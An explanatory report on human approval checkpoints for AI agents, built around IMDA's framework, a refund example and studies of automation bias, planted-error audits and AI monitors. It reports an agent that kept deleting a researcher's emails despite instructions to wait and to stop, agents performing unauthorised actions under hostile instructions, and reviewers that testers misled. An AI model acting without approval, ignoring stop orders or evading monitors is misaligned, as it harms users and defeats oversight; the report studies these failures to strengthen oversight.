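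Written reasoning is still useful for finding faults. When Google and Singapore government agencies tested an agent that filled in applications for social assistance, it often included irrelevant personal details. Its written reasoning sometimes contained the assumption that it had to include everything it had received. This gave the testers a possible cause, which they could check by changing the agent's instructions. An approver with 36 seconds to decide on a payment cannot run such a check and needs facts from a source other than the agent.

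### When an agent forgets to ask

A well-designed approval request doesn't help if the agent acts without sending it. In February 2026, a safety researcher at Meta told a personal assistant agent running on OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and to do nothing until told to. It began deleting emails anyway, "speedrun deleting" the inbox in the researcher's words (Fortune, 2026). Screenshots described on software developer Simon Willison's blog show that it continued despite several messages telling it to stop.

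The researcher blamed the size of the inbox. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long task the software may condense earlier text to make room, a process called *compaction*. The software condensed the text containing the instruction to wait, and apparently left the instruction out. The same instruction had worked well in a small test inbox.

The full cause is less certain. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the researcher had earlier deleted instructions telling the agent to be proactive, but may have missed some. In either case, the only protection for the emails was an instruction that the model had to retain and follow.

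### Approval outside the model

IMDA distinguishes prompt-layer controls, which exist only as written instructions to the model, from system-level controls, which other software enforces. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026) on the responsible use of OpenClaw recommends system-level approval where possible, especially for high-stakes and irreversible actions, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction. The framework adds that users tend to write such instructions inconsistently, whereas a company can enforce one software rule for everyone.

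At the retailer, a system-level checkpoint could deny the agent direct access to the payment system and allow it only to submit refund requests. Separate software would send any request above S$200 to the supervisor and release the money only after receiving approval from the supervisor's own account. The software would still hold the payment if the agent failed to apply the rule or if a customer's message led it to treat the refund as already approved.

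Hossain and colleagues tested a related control, a gate that blocks an action if separate monitoring software finds that the action breaks the user's policy or cannot tell whether it does. They ran two small language models through tasks containing hostile instructions. The models carried out unauthorised actions in 52 and 58 of 120 runs without the gate, and in 6 and 7 with it. They proposed just as many unsafe actions with the gate as without it, so the reduction came from blocking actions rather than from the agents behaving better.

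The gate can stop only the dangerous actions it recognises. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) presents software that uses a language model to sort an agent's tools into categories, such as spending or deleting, and then applies the user's rules. In a simulation, the software failed to stop 14% of the tools that a rule should have blocked. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced this to 11%. For a payment tool, the retailer can avoid this risk by listing the tool by name.

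An agent must also be unable to switch off the approval control. IMDA advises keeping safeguards such as kill switches and logs in a separate system that the agent cannot reach or change. Approval rules should be protected in the same way. The retailer should be careful about accepting approvals by chat message, since OpenClaw may take instructions from anyone in a shared channel. A "yes" from a colleague or an intruder could then release a refund that only the supervisor may approve.

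The *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency gives individuals the same recommendation as IMDA, but private users can seldom build such systems. They may still be able to use existing permissions. If an email service lets an agent read messages but not delete them, the agent cannot empty the inbox, even if it forgets its instructions.

IMDA also recommends testing before launch that approval works, including during long tasks. If someone asks the agent to "clean up the folder", it should show what it plans to delete and wait for approval. The February incident shows why tests should include long tasks, because an agent that waits for approval in a folder of 20 files may not do so in one of 20,000.

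### When nobody answers

IMDA's default of refusing requests keeps checkpoints working when no supervisor can be reached. If the retailer's software instead treated ten minutes of silence as consent, actions would go ahead unreviewed while the supervisor was at lunch, and an attacker could get a payment through by crashing the approval system. The agent in the midnight booking example acted alone because its user was asleep. Refusal by default would have made it wait until morning.

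Hossain and colleagues measured how much refusals reduce the completion of legitimate tasks. One of their two agents completed 87% of these tasks without the gate and 83% with it. When the monitor's records were incomplete, the gate more often blocked actions it could not assess, and the figure fell to 77%. Better records can therefore reduce the number of legitimate tasks that a cautious default prevents. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending uncertain cases to a person and clearly stating what evidence is missing, which helps as long as somebody is available.

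IMDA also recommends that the deployer check what an agent does after a refusal. An agent that cannot pay a S$900 refund might offer S$900 in store credit, which may need no approval. The retailer could avoid this by putting the whole claim on hold until the supervisor responds.

### How long an approval lasts

An approval can last for one action, for a session or indefinitely. One-time approval suits payments, and it should cover only the details the approver saw. Hossain and colleagues' gate ties each approval to those details. If the agent changes the recipient of a refund after a supervisor has approved it, the software should require a new approval.

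Approval for a session suits a series of similar, reversible actions, such as edits to a draft. But a session may last for days if the agent works without a break, so the deployer should also set a limit in hours.

Permanent approval saves the most time and is the hardest to define. CodeBuddy requests approval again when a command resembles a permanently approved one but looks riskier. In the documentation-fetching example, the later version begins the same way but has a second command attached. Software that compared only the beginning would allow the later version without asking for approval again.

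A command that was safe when approved can become dangerous later. If an engineer permanently approves running "setup.py" and the agent then rewrites that script, the same command will run different code. The approval should lapse when the script changes.

People are also reluctant to decide in advance. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user asked for. One group approved each action. Another decided only the cases a model referred to them. The third group first set rules on whether to allow, be asked about or never permit four kinds of action: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

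Participants who set rules blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% for those who approved each action individually and 54% for those who had help from a model. The permanent permissions were not the main cause of the lower rate, since only 15 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group did so automatically. The group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, and when the agent asked about an excessive action, participants approved it two times out of three. Yan cautions that the three designs differed in several ways, so the study cannot show why people with rules approved more.

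Participants set only 16 "never" rules, but these blocked 31 excessive actions without needing anyone's attention. Ten of the rules concerned private information, which no legitimate action in the study required, so refusing outright caused fewer problems there than it might in real life. The retailer could still apply the idea by letting approvals expire but keeping a supervisor's refusals in force until someone changes them.

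## Automation bias and empty approval

Yan's results suggest that a checkpoint can achieve little even when software enforces it perfectly, because the person approving requests may agree to most of them. IMDA attributes this risk largely to *automation bias*, or over-trust in a system that has been reliable so far. IMDA considers this bias a bigger concern now because people are supervising increasingly capable agents.

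### Automation bias and similar problems

Automation bias could lead the retailer's supervisor to approve the S$900 television refund. The supervisor notices that the courier's record is blank but, because the agent has been right for months, assumes it found confirmation somewhere else. *Alert fatigue*, the decline in attention that too many requests cause, could lead to the same approval. In that case, the supervisor never looks at the courier's record because this is the 90th request of the day.

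Alert fatigue builds up over many requests, but automation bias can affect even the first one of the morning. A break or a shorter queue would help a tired supervisor, but not one who believes the agent is always right.

*Rubber-stamping* means approving an action without examining it, whatever the reason. Supervisors may do it because they are tired or trust the agent too much. A supervisor whose manager complains about every late refund may also do it, even while alert and suspicious of the agent.

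Relying on an agent can be reasonable. If the retailer has carefully audited 5,000 refunds below S$50 and found two errors, a supervisor has good reason to spend little time on such refunds. Trust becomes bias when the supervisor stops adjusting it to new evidence, such as a blank courier record or a new version of the model. Researchers need to measure how often people accept correct advice as well as how often they reject wrong advice, because someone who rejected everything would never accept an error but would get no benefit from the system.

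IMDA also warns that human-like design may influence the people who oversee agents. A message such as "I've double-checked this with the courier for you" sounds like a conscientious colleague, although it contains no more evidence than a database entry reading "return confirmed". *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested this directly.

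Over-trust can lead a person to follow wrong advice (an error of *commission*), as the supervisor does with the television, or to fail to act because the system raised no alarm (an error of *omission*). The retailer risks errors of omission if nobody ever looks at the 900 small refunds because the agent hasn't reported a problem with them. A checkpoint for large refunds doesn't prevent these errors.

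### Why a reliable agent gets less attention

Psychologists studied this problem in aircraft cockpits and control rooms long before language models existed. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". One is that automating routine work leaves people to supervise it but takes away the practice they need to step in. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they distinguished complacency, a tendency to rely on automated advice, from bias, a tendency to adopt it without checking it independently. They explained both by how people divide their limited attention.

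On this account, a supervisor may stop checking carefully because the checks are no longer worth the time, rather than out of laziness. Under the assumptions used earlier to set the approval threshold, a careful check of a S$300 refund costs S$1 and saves an average of S$2.40 when the agent's error rate is 1%. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, the same check saves only S$0.24, and the supervisor should spend the time on something else.

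A supervisor who starts checking less carefully will do so for every refund, including the rare wrong one. The supervisor's estimate of the agent's reliability may also be out of date. After a model update, the error rate could return to 1% while the supervisor still checks as if it were 0.1%.

Missed errors make this worse because they make the agent's record look better than it is. If 1% of refunds are wrong and the supervisor catches 30% of those, the supervisor sees one wrong refund in about 333 and may conclude that the agent makes mistakes less than a third as often as it does. The supervisor may then check even less and miss more errors. Complaints could correct this impression, but customers who receive S$900 too much rarely complain.

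People who use agents describe something similar. Before the experiment in *Looks Fine to Me*, the researchers interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One said of the system, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

The experiment hints at how quickly this can happen. Each participant completed six programming tasks with an agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the supplied checks, and in two it passed them despite a hidden defect. Participants fixed the hidden defect in 12 of 24 tasks that came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between.

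If this pattern is real, a single success was enough to undo the warning, but the 11 tasks came from only six people. Participants also caught about 40% of hidden defects whether or not they had already seen a visible failure, so the effect depends entirely on the timing.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, 70.1% of survey respondents said they paid more attention to an agent when the work was important or risky. One interviewee had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. Another paid less attention as permission requests became familiar, and a third often approved them without much thought because of a deadline.

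This supports IMDA's advice to reserve approval for important actions. But people can respond only to the risk they notice, and the refund for the missing television looks much like the other 99 large refunds that day. Noticing the difference also takes effort. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that an approver has to judge each step as an expert while keeping track of the agent's goals, plan and earlier actions. Current interfaces do little to help approvers remember all of this.

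### Experiments with clinicians

Much of the experimental evidence on wrong AI advice comes from medicine. A clinician given a suggested diagnosis is in a similar position to a supervisor given a recommended refund. But most clinicians in these experiments used advice tools, and none supervised an agent that acts, so applying the results to approval checkpoints requires some guesswork.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists rated a mammogram correctly.

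| Radiologists' experience | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. A simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, also found much less automation bias among participants with more radiological training, but it included only about 20 residents, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

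*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

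These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received the unaltered recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, the doctors lost about 28 points on each. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

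Explanations don't reliably prevent automation bias. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing clinicians image-based explanations of the AI's advice did not significantly reduce this loss.

Citations can even make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions alone. The physicians then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answers. Overall, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

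In 48 cases the physicians were right and the system was wrong, and the physicians kept their own answer in 31 of them. They did so in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no support for the system's answer in its sources, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought a source supported it.

Chanda and colleagues conclude that the physicians were discerning, because automation bias would have pushed their resistance close to zero. That is a demanding standard for bias. IMDA's definition requires only over-trust, so a physician who gives up a correct answer because of a misleading citation may well be showing automation bias. The retailer faces the same danger if it attaches a courier's document to each refund request, because a document about a different parcel could reassure the supervisor more than no document at all.

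Other studies found less harm. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of the cells in a sample. They abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, and corrected a mistake of their own in another 29. Time pressure did not make them abandon correct judgements more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The 560 assessments include some in which the advice was correct, so the rate when the advice was wrong was higher than 7%.

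*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics. Software did little better than chance at distinguishing notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the researchers did not plant errors for the physicians to catch. The physicians could also examine and question their own patients.

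Clinicians have independent information that many people who approve agents' actions lack, and this difference is probably important. Chanda and colleagues' physicians had even written down an answer before they saw the AI's. The retailer's supervisor starts from the agent's conclusion and may have nothing to compare it with. Clinicians also saw errors more often, with between 30% and 50% of the advice wrong in the mammogram experiment and the altered half of the Pakistani trial. The refund agent is wrong about 1% of the time, so its supervisor has far less reason to stay suspicious.

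### How often users of coding agents approve

The largest set of figures on approval of agents' actions comes from Anthropic, which wants to replace much of that approval. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that its coding agent would, by default, stop asking users to approve individual actions. Instead, a *classifier*, software that sorts actions into safe and risky, would let most proceed and block the dangerous ones.

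Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that turns these requests off, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

A 97% approval rate does not by itself prove that reviewers are rubber-stamping requests. Anthropic acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of those. To measure how many dangerous actions people let through, researchers need to know which actions are dangerous.

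Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study measured. At some point in each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it would not run anything dangerous. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

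Alert fatigue and automation bias would each produce this decline, because 50 harmless requests both tire people and reassure them. Testing some people after a long break could help separate the two explanations. If their performance recovered, fatigue would be the more likely cause.

The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands and missed 116. The testers refused only six of those 116, so in this experiment, adding a human reviewer to the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

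Anthropic published these results a week before the new default took effect, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked in an artificial environment where a deleted database would not have harmed them, and people protecting their own files might look more carefully. The announcement also does not report how often the classifier blocked harmless commands in the experiment, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command.

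Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

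*Looks Fine to Me*, an academic experiment, found higher catch rates. Participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects (28%) in the first round. After seeing how their first three solutions had performed, they fixed 18 of 35 (51%) in the second. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Skilled programmers did better than others, although the most advanced group had only seven people, while frequent users of agents did not.

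The researchers had warned participants that the supplied checks covered only basic functions. Professionals may make a similar mistake. Dhanorkar and Passi found that some developers treat test results as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct. They have partly shifted their trust from the agent to the tests, which helps only if the tests cover the errors that matter.

People may check less when checking rarely turns anything up, which could explain part of the difference between the experiments. Unsafe actions were common in Hossain and colleagues' study, and even participants with the barest display rejected a much larger share of them than Anthropic's testers did, who saw one dangerous command among dozens of ordinary ones. The comparison is only suggestive because the studies used different people, tasks and displays.

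### How many errors get through

A low catch rate does not necessarily make a deployment more dangerous, since the number of missed errors also depends on how many the agent makes. If a person reviews every action:

missed errors = error rate × (1 − catch rate)

The table applies this to 1,000 refunds. The first row shows a poor agent with an alert reviewer, and the other rows show a better agent with a less attentive reviewer.

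| Error rate | Catch rate | Wrong refunds | Caught | Missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 100 | 80 | 20 | 2% |
| 3% | 30% | 30 | 9 | 21 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 30% | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0.7% |
| 1% | 0% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1% |

When the agent's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the retailer is better off even though its reviewer now misses most errors, and would be even if the reviewer approved everything. So the system as a whole can become safer even as approval becomes less meaningful. But if the agent's error rate falls only to 3% and the share of errors the reviewer catches falls to 30%, slightly more errors get through than before.

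Approval also becomes a slow way to find errors. At two minutes per review, the attentive reviewer of the poor agent finds a wrong refund every 25 minutes. A reviewer who catches 30% of the 1% agent's errors needs about 11 hours to find one.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which a low AI error rate helped keep harm rare. Wrong AI predictions misled pathologists in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. The AI was wrong in only 120 observations, so the pathologists adopted its harmful errors a tenth of the time. Both their resistance and the model's accuracy kept the total down. If the model had been wrong ten times as often and the pathologists had resisted its errors at the same rate, the harm would have risen to about 2%.

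An error count doesn't measure how bad the errors are. Suppose the 20 errors that got past the poor agent's reviewer cost S$50 each, or S$1,000 in total. The seven that get past the better agent's reviewer would do more damage if they cost more than about S$143 each. This could easily happen, because developers tend to fix frequent, obvious mistakes first, such as a misplaced decimal point, and reviewers also notice these most easily. The remaining errors may be unusual ones, such as a refund to a skilled fraudster whose documents all look genuine.

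Deployers also tend to give a reliable agent more to do. If the retailer responds to the lower error rate by having the agent handle ten times as many refunds, 70 errors will get through instead of 20, even though each refund is less likely to go wrong. The retailer may also raise the amount the agent can pay. It should therefore estimate the total loss from missed errors whenever it expands the agent's job, instead of relying on the error rate.

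### Green's case against human oversight rules

If reviewers approve almost everything, a rule that requires their approval could do harm by making a bad system look safe. Ben Green made this argument about government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which surveys 41 policies. The policies depend on people being able to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes. Green says the evidence suggests they cannot, so the requirement leaves the algorithm's faults in place but still legitimises it, because the agency can point to a human who is supposedly in control. When something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can avoid accountability by blaming that person.

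Green proposes replacing human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its staff could oversee it as planned. The public would then review the justification before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

IMDA accepts much of the premise about human ability, so it advises deployers to audit whether oversight works. The experiments support its warning about continuous oversight, particularly for long runs of similar requests, but they do not show that people can never oversee a machine. Physicians resisted wrong advice in about two-thirds of the cases where they had been right, and Green acknowledges that staff using one child-welfare tool overrode many of its errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that the tools for overseeing agents are poorly designed, which may explain some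 of the difficulty, and deployers can improve those tools.

The charge of legitimising bad systems is harder to dismiss, because admitting a weakness does not stop companies from exploiting it. A retailer could adopt IMDA's triggers, appoint a supervisor and tell customers that "a human approves every large refund" without learning how many wrong refunds that person catches. The framework does not set a minimum catch rate for a checkpoint to count as a safeguard.

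Other parts of the framework make this abuse less likely. IMDA tells deployers to restrict an agent's tools and permissions before they rely on reviewers, and says that some tasks are unsuitable for agents. The organisation also remains accountable under the framework, so the retailer cannot respond to a wronged customer by blaming the supervisor. Green's objection therefore applies mainly to a deployer that adopts the checkpoints but neglects the rest of the framework, which IMDA cannot prevent because the framework is voluntary.

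Green was also writing about governments. Public review of a welfare office's algorithms makes sense because people who need welfare payments cannot go to a different office. There is little need for the public to approve a shop's refund agent. The argument is stronger for agents in Singapore's public service, but IMDA's framework does not include the kind of public review Green wants.

Defenders of checkpoints can reply that well-placed ones still catch errors. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of requests to approve individual actions, but 39% of the plans it presents. Many of the plan rejections may reflect a change of mind or a preference rather than a caught error, but the difference suggests that people engage more with a plan than with another command. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, people supervising a web agent avoided more manipulative designs largely because they stopped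 it when it did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the full terms and conditions. They abandoned some tasks as a result, but they prevented harm.

That reply justifies keeping some checkpoints, but a deployer still should not assume that its own checkpoints work. Before letting the agent handle a new kind of refund, the retailer should ask whether it would still do so if the supervisor approved every request. It might accept one wrong refund of around S$300 a day, but probably not one of S$5,000 for a piece of jewellery. If it would not accept the loss, a click on "approve" is too weak a safeguard, and an employee should examine the receipt and the returned item and decide before seeing the agent's recommendation.

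## Checking whether human oversight works

A retailer that relies on a supervisor to approve refunds needs to know how many wrong refunds the supervisor stops. IMDA suggests tracking two figures and doing one kind of analysis, and it recommends automated monitoring to back up human reviewers.

### The audit measures in Version 1.5

- *Override rate* is the share of all reviewed agent actions that humans reject or modify. A low rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping.
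- *Response time* is how long a reviewer takes over each action. A short time may be a sign of automation bias or fatigue.
- *Outlier analysis* looks for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from the norm, which may mean that something has compromised their oversight. A supervisor who approves every refund from one address, for example, may be working with a fraudster.

All three measures are easy to calculate, because the retailer's payment software can record who decided what and when. IMDA sets no thresholds and describes each result only as a possible sign of trouble. It is right to be cautious, because none of the measures shows whether a reviewer's decisions were correct.

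### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

Suppose the supervisor rejects 2 of every 100 large refunds. If the supervisor never rejects a valid refund, then:

override rate = error rate × catch rate

An override rate of 2% could mean that the agent is wrong 2% of the time and the supervisor catches every error, or that the agent is wrong 10% of the time and the supervisor catches a fifth of the errors. If the supervisor sometimes rejects valid refunds, some of the overrides are themselves mistakes, and the share of errors caught could be even lower.

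| Wrong refunds per 100 | Wrong refunds rejected | Valid refunds rejected | Override rate | Wrong refunds paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2% | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 0 | 2% | 8 |
| 10 | 0 | 2 | 2% | 10 |

A falling override rate is just as hard to interpret, because the agent may have improved or the supervisor may have stopped checking its work. The rate can also be high because a supervisor tidies the wording of every customer email, even if they have never stopped a wrong payment. The retailer should therefore count wording edits separately from rejections and changes to the amount or recipient.

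The retailer could find the missed errors by having someone recheck approved refunds without time pressure. But perhaps only 7 in 1,000 approved refunds are wrong, so finding those 7 would mean rechecking all 1,000, which would take about 167 hours at ten minutes each.

### Planting known errors

A quicker check is to plant errors among the real requests and count how many the supervisor rejects. The retailer could copy an old incorrect refund, change the names and dates, and put it in the supervisor's queue. Software outside the agent would keep a list of the planted requests to prevent them from being paid, and would tell the supervisor after each decision whether the request was a test.

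*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends planting errors to test human reviewers, a method missing from IMDA's list of audit methods. It advises deployers to track how many of these errors reviewers detect, as well as their override rates and response times. It also suggests replaying past cases that experts have judged without time pressure.

Suppose the retailer plants two wrong refunds a day for 20 working days, and the supervisor rejects 28 of the 40. The estimated catch rate is 70%, but with so few tests, the 95% confidence interval (a standard measure of the uncertainty due to chance) runs from about 55% to 82%. If the supervisor rejected 280 out of 400, the interval would run from about 65% to 74%.

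The retailer can also use the catch rate to estimate how many real errors the supervisor missed. Over the same 20 days, the supervisor reviews 2,000 real refunds and correctly rejects 14. If those 14 are 70% of the wrong refunds, there were about 20 in total and about six got through. Across the interval, the number missed would range from about three to about 11.

These estimates are reliable only if planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. That is difficult to arrange, because the retailer can copy only errors that somebody has already found. It should therefore also plant some errors invented by people who know how fraudsters work. It should plant unusual but valid refunds too, to check that the supervisor does not reject anything odd.

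Planting errors probably also makes the supervisor more alert. The real queue contains about one wrong refund a day, so planting two more triples the number the supervisor sees. The added alertness is useful while the tests continue, but the measured catch rate may not last if the retailer stops them.

Anthropic ran a test of this kind with 1,053 testers. It measured the group's catch rate quite precisely, at between 12% and 16%, but each tester got only one planted command, which is far too few to judge any individual.

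### Evidence from airport screening

Many airports have long planted errors in this way. Their software adds stored images of guns, knives or bombs to the X-ray images of real passengers' bags. When a screener presses the button to report a threat, the software immediately shows whether the threat was a planted image.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million such tests of 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The airport planted an image in 2.9% of bags. To find out how many tests it takes to tell good screeners from bad ones, the researchers first measured *reliability*, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that comes from real differences between them rather than luck. A reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication, took about 100 tests per screener when the tests were reasonably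 hard. A reliability of 0.8 took an average of 214.

They then compared these scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. A screener whose score on planted images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding a real item. Planted errors can therefore measure a useful skill. But screeners found planted images more often than real items, so a screener who catches 90% of planted images probably catches fewer than 90% of real items.

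Scores on the planted images rose over the four years. As more screeners approached full marks, the tests became worse at distinguishing between them. The screeners may have improved, or they may have learned to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average score nears 90%. The retailer would likewise have to keep changing its fake refunds.

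The airport's figures will not apply exactly to the retailer, because screeners look for physical objects while the retailer's supervisor judges whether a claim is true. The method should still work wherever a deployer can create realistic errors and stop them from doing harm.

### Fast answers, random rejections and careful outliers

A short response time can be a sign of skill or of a better display. An experienced supervisor may recognise a routine return in ten seconds. With the checklist display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested, people found errors faster and were about as accurate. If the retailer adopted such a display, the fall in response times would look worrying in its audit even though the reviews were no worse.

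Long response times can also mislead, because they include time the supervisor spends on other things, such as answering the phone. Even real effort may achieve little, as when participants in *Looks Fine to Me* ran generic checks that could not reveal the defect. That study separately measured how well people thought they had overseen the agent, what they did, and whether they caught the errors, but response time is evidence only of what they did.

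The retailer would learn more from recording what the supervisor opened than from timing the approval. Approving the S$900 television refund without opening the courier's record is a bad sign, however long it took. Extremely short times are still worth investigating, since nobody can read a claim in two seconds.

The override rate is easy to manipulate. A supervisor who knows that managers distrust low rates could reject 5% of requests at random. Over 20 days, this would block 99 valid refunds and catch, on average, one of the 20 wrong ones. The supervisor's 5% override rate would look better than the 0.7% rate of a colleague who caught 14 wrong refunds and rejected nothing else. Deployers should never set a target for overrides, and should check a sample of rejections to see whether they were justified.

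Suppose four supervisors each reject 1% of refunds and a fifth rejects 6%. If the agent is wrong 6% of the time, the outlier may be the only careful reviewer. The fifth supervisor might also handle electronics, which attract more fraud, or might have had an unusual day. A supervisor who reviews 100 requests a day and has a long-run override rate of 2% will reject none on about 13% of days, and five or more on about 5% of days. If all five supervisors approve everything, the analysis finds no outlier.

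To find out who is right, the retailer could give the same 50 cases to the outlier and a colleague, without telling either what the other decided. A senior employee with enough time would then settle the disagreements. Outlier analysis can help the retailer choose whose work to examine, but the retailer should not discipline anyone because of it.

### Monitoring the people who approve

All these audits monitor employees, and the results can affect their jobs. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores on planted images, and EU rules require extra training for those who fall below a threshold. Buser and colleagues note that experts recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person. If the retailer needed as many tests as the airport and planted two errors a day, it would take about five months to reach that reliability. The 40 results from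 one month could justify a conversation with the supervisor, but not a dismissal.

The retailer should tell supervisors that it plants errors, but not when. The airport's screeners knew about their tests, and the tests still worked. Supervisors who discover secret tests may reasonably conclude that their employer is trying to trap them. The retailer should also decide in advance who may see individual results and when it will delete them.

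The retailer should first use the results to improve the checkpoint. If every supervisor misses the same planted refund, the request probably lacks some important information. If misses become more common after the 60th request of the day, the queue is too long. Without this step, management could use a low catch rate to blame the supervisor, making them even more of a moral crumple zone. The retailer should therefore report each score with the workload and the time allowed. It would be unfair for a manager who has pressed supervisors to work faster to call their quick reviews negligent.

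### Automated monitoring

Human audits happen after the event and cover only the actions that reach a reviewer. IMDA therefore recommends real-time monitoring software, which could also watch the 900 small refunds that no supervisor sees. It describes three methods:

- *Alerts on logged events* use fixed rules. The retailer's software might raise an alert when the agent tries to open staff records or calls the payment tool ten times in a minute.
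- *Anomaly detection* uses statistics to find unusual behaviour, such as a sudden rise in refunds for one product.
- *Agents that monitor other agents* can spot inconsistencies that are hard to define in advance, such as a refund whose stated reason contradicts the customer's message.

Each alert should lead to a response that matches the risk. According to IMDA, a person can review low-priority alerts at a scheduled time, while a serious one may require halting the agent. After a catastrophic failure, the deployer may have to shut the agent down and switch to a fallback. IMDA also wants logs that nobody can delete, and some human review to detect problems that no rule covers.

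False alarms limit how much this helps. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of wrong refunds and 5% of valid ones. Of the 900 small refunds, nine are wrong, and the monitor flags eight of them along with about 45 valid ones. The supervisor needs another hour and three-quarters to review these 53 alerts at two minutes each, and only about 15% of them are real errors.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which concerns agents that do AI research, warns that a surge of alerts could make people take much longer to review and fix problems. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) modelled reviewers who tire with each request, and found that a monitor that refers more actions to them can make the result less safe. The study did not test people, so it does not show how many alerts would be too many at the retailer. But it supports treating the supervisor's attention as limited and reserving it for the alerts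 where a mistake would do the most harm.

### Should monitors replace approvals?

IMDA says that monitoring should complement human oversight. The companies that make coding agents have gone further and let AI systems take over most approvals. Anthropic did so after an experiment in which its classifier blocked far more of the dangerous commands than human testers did.

OpenAI uses a second agent to review a coding agent's actions when they need approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its use inside the company with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed within a sandbox and needed no approval. Manual approval would have interrupted people for each of the other 720. The reviewer agent approved 713 of them and denied seven. After four of the denials the coding agent found a safer way to continue, and after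 the other three it stopped to ask the user.

The reviewer agent therefore has an override rate of about 1%, compared with 3% for Claude Code's human users. This figure is as ambiguous for software as for a person, so OpenAI also tested the reviewer on artificial examples of dangerous actions. The reviewer denied 90.3% of the examples in which an agent went further than the user intended. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer, and caution that it may not detect an agent that deliberately hides its intentions.

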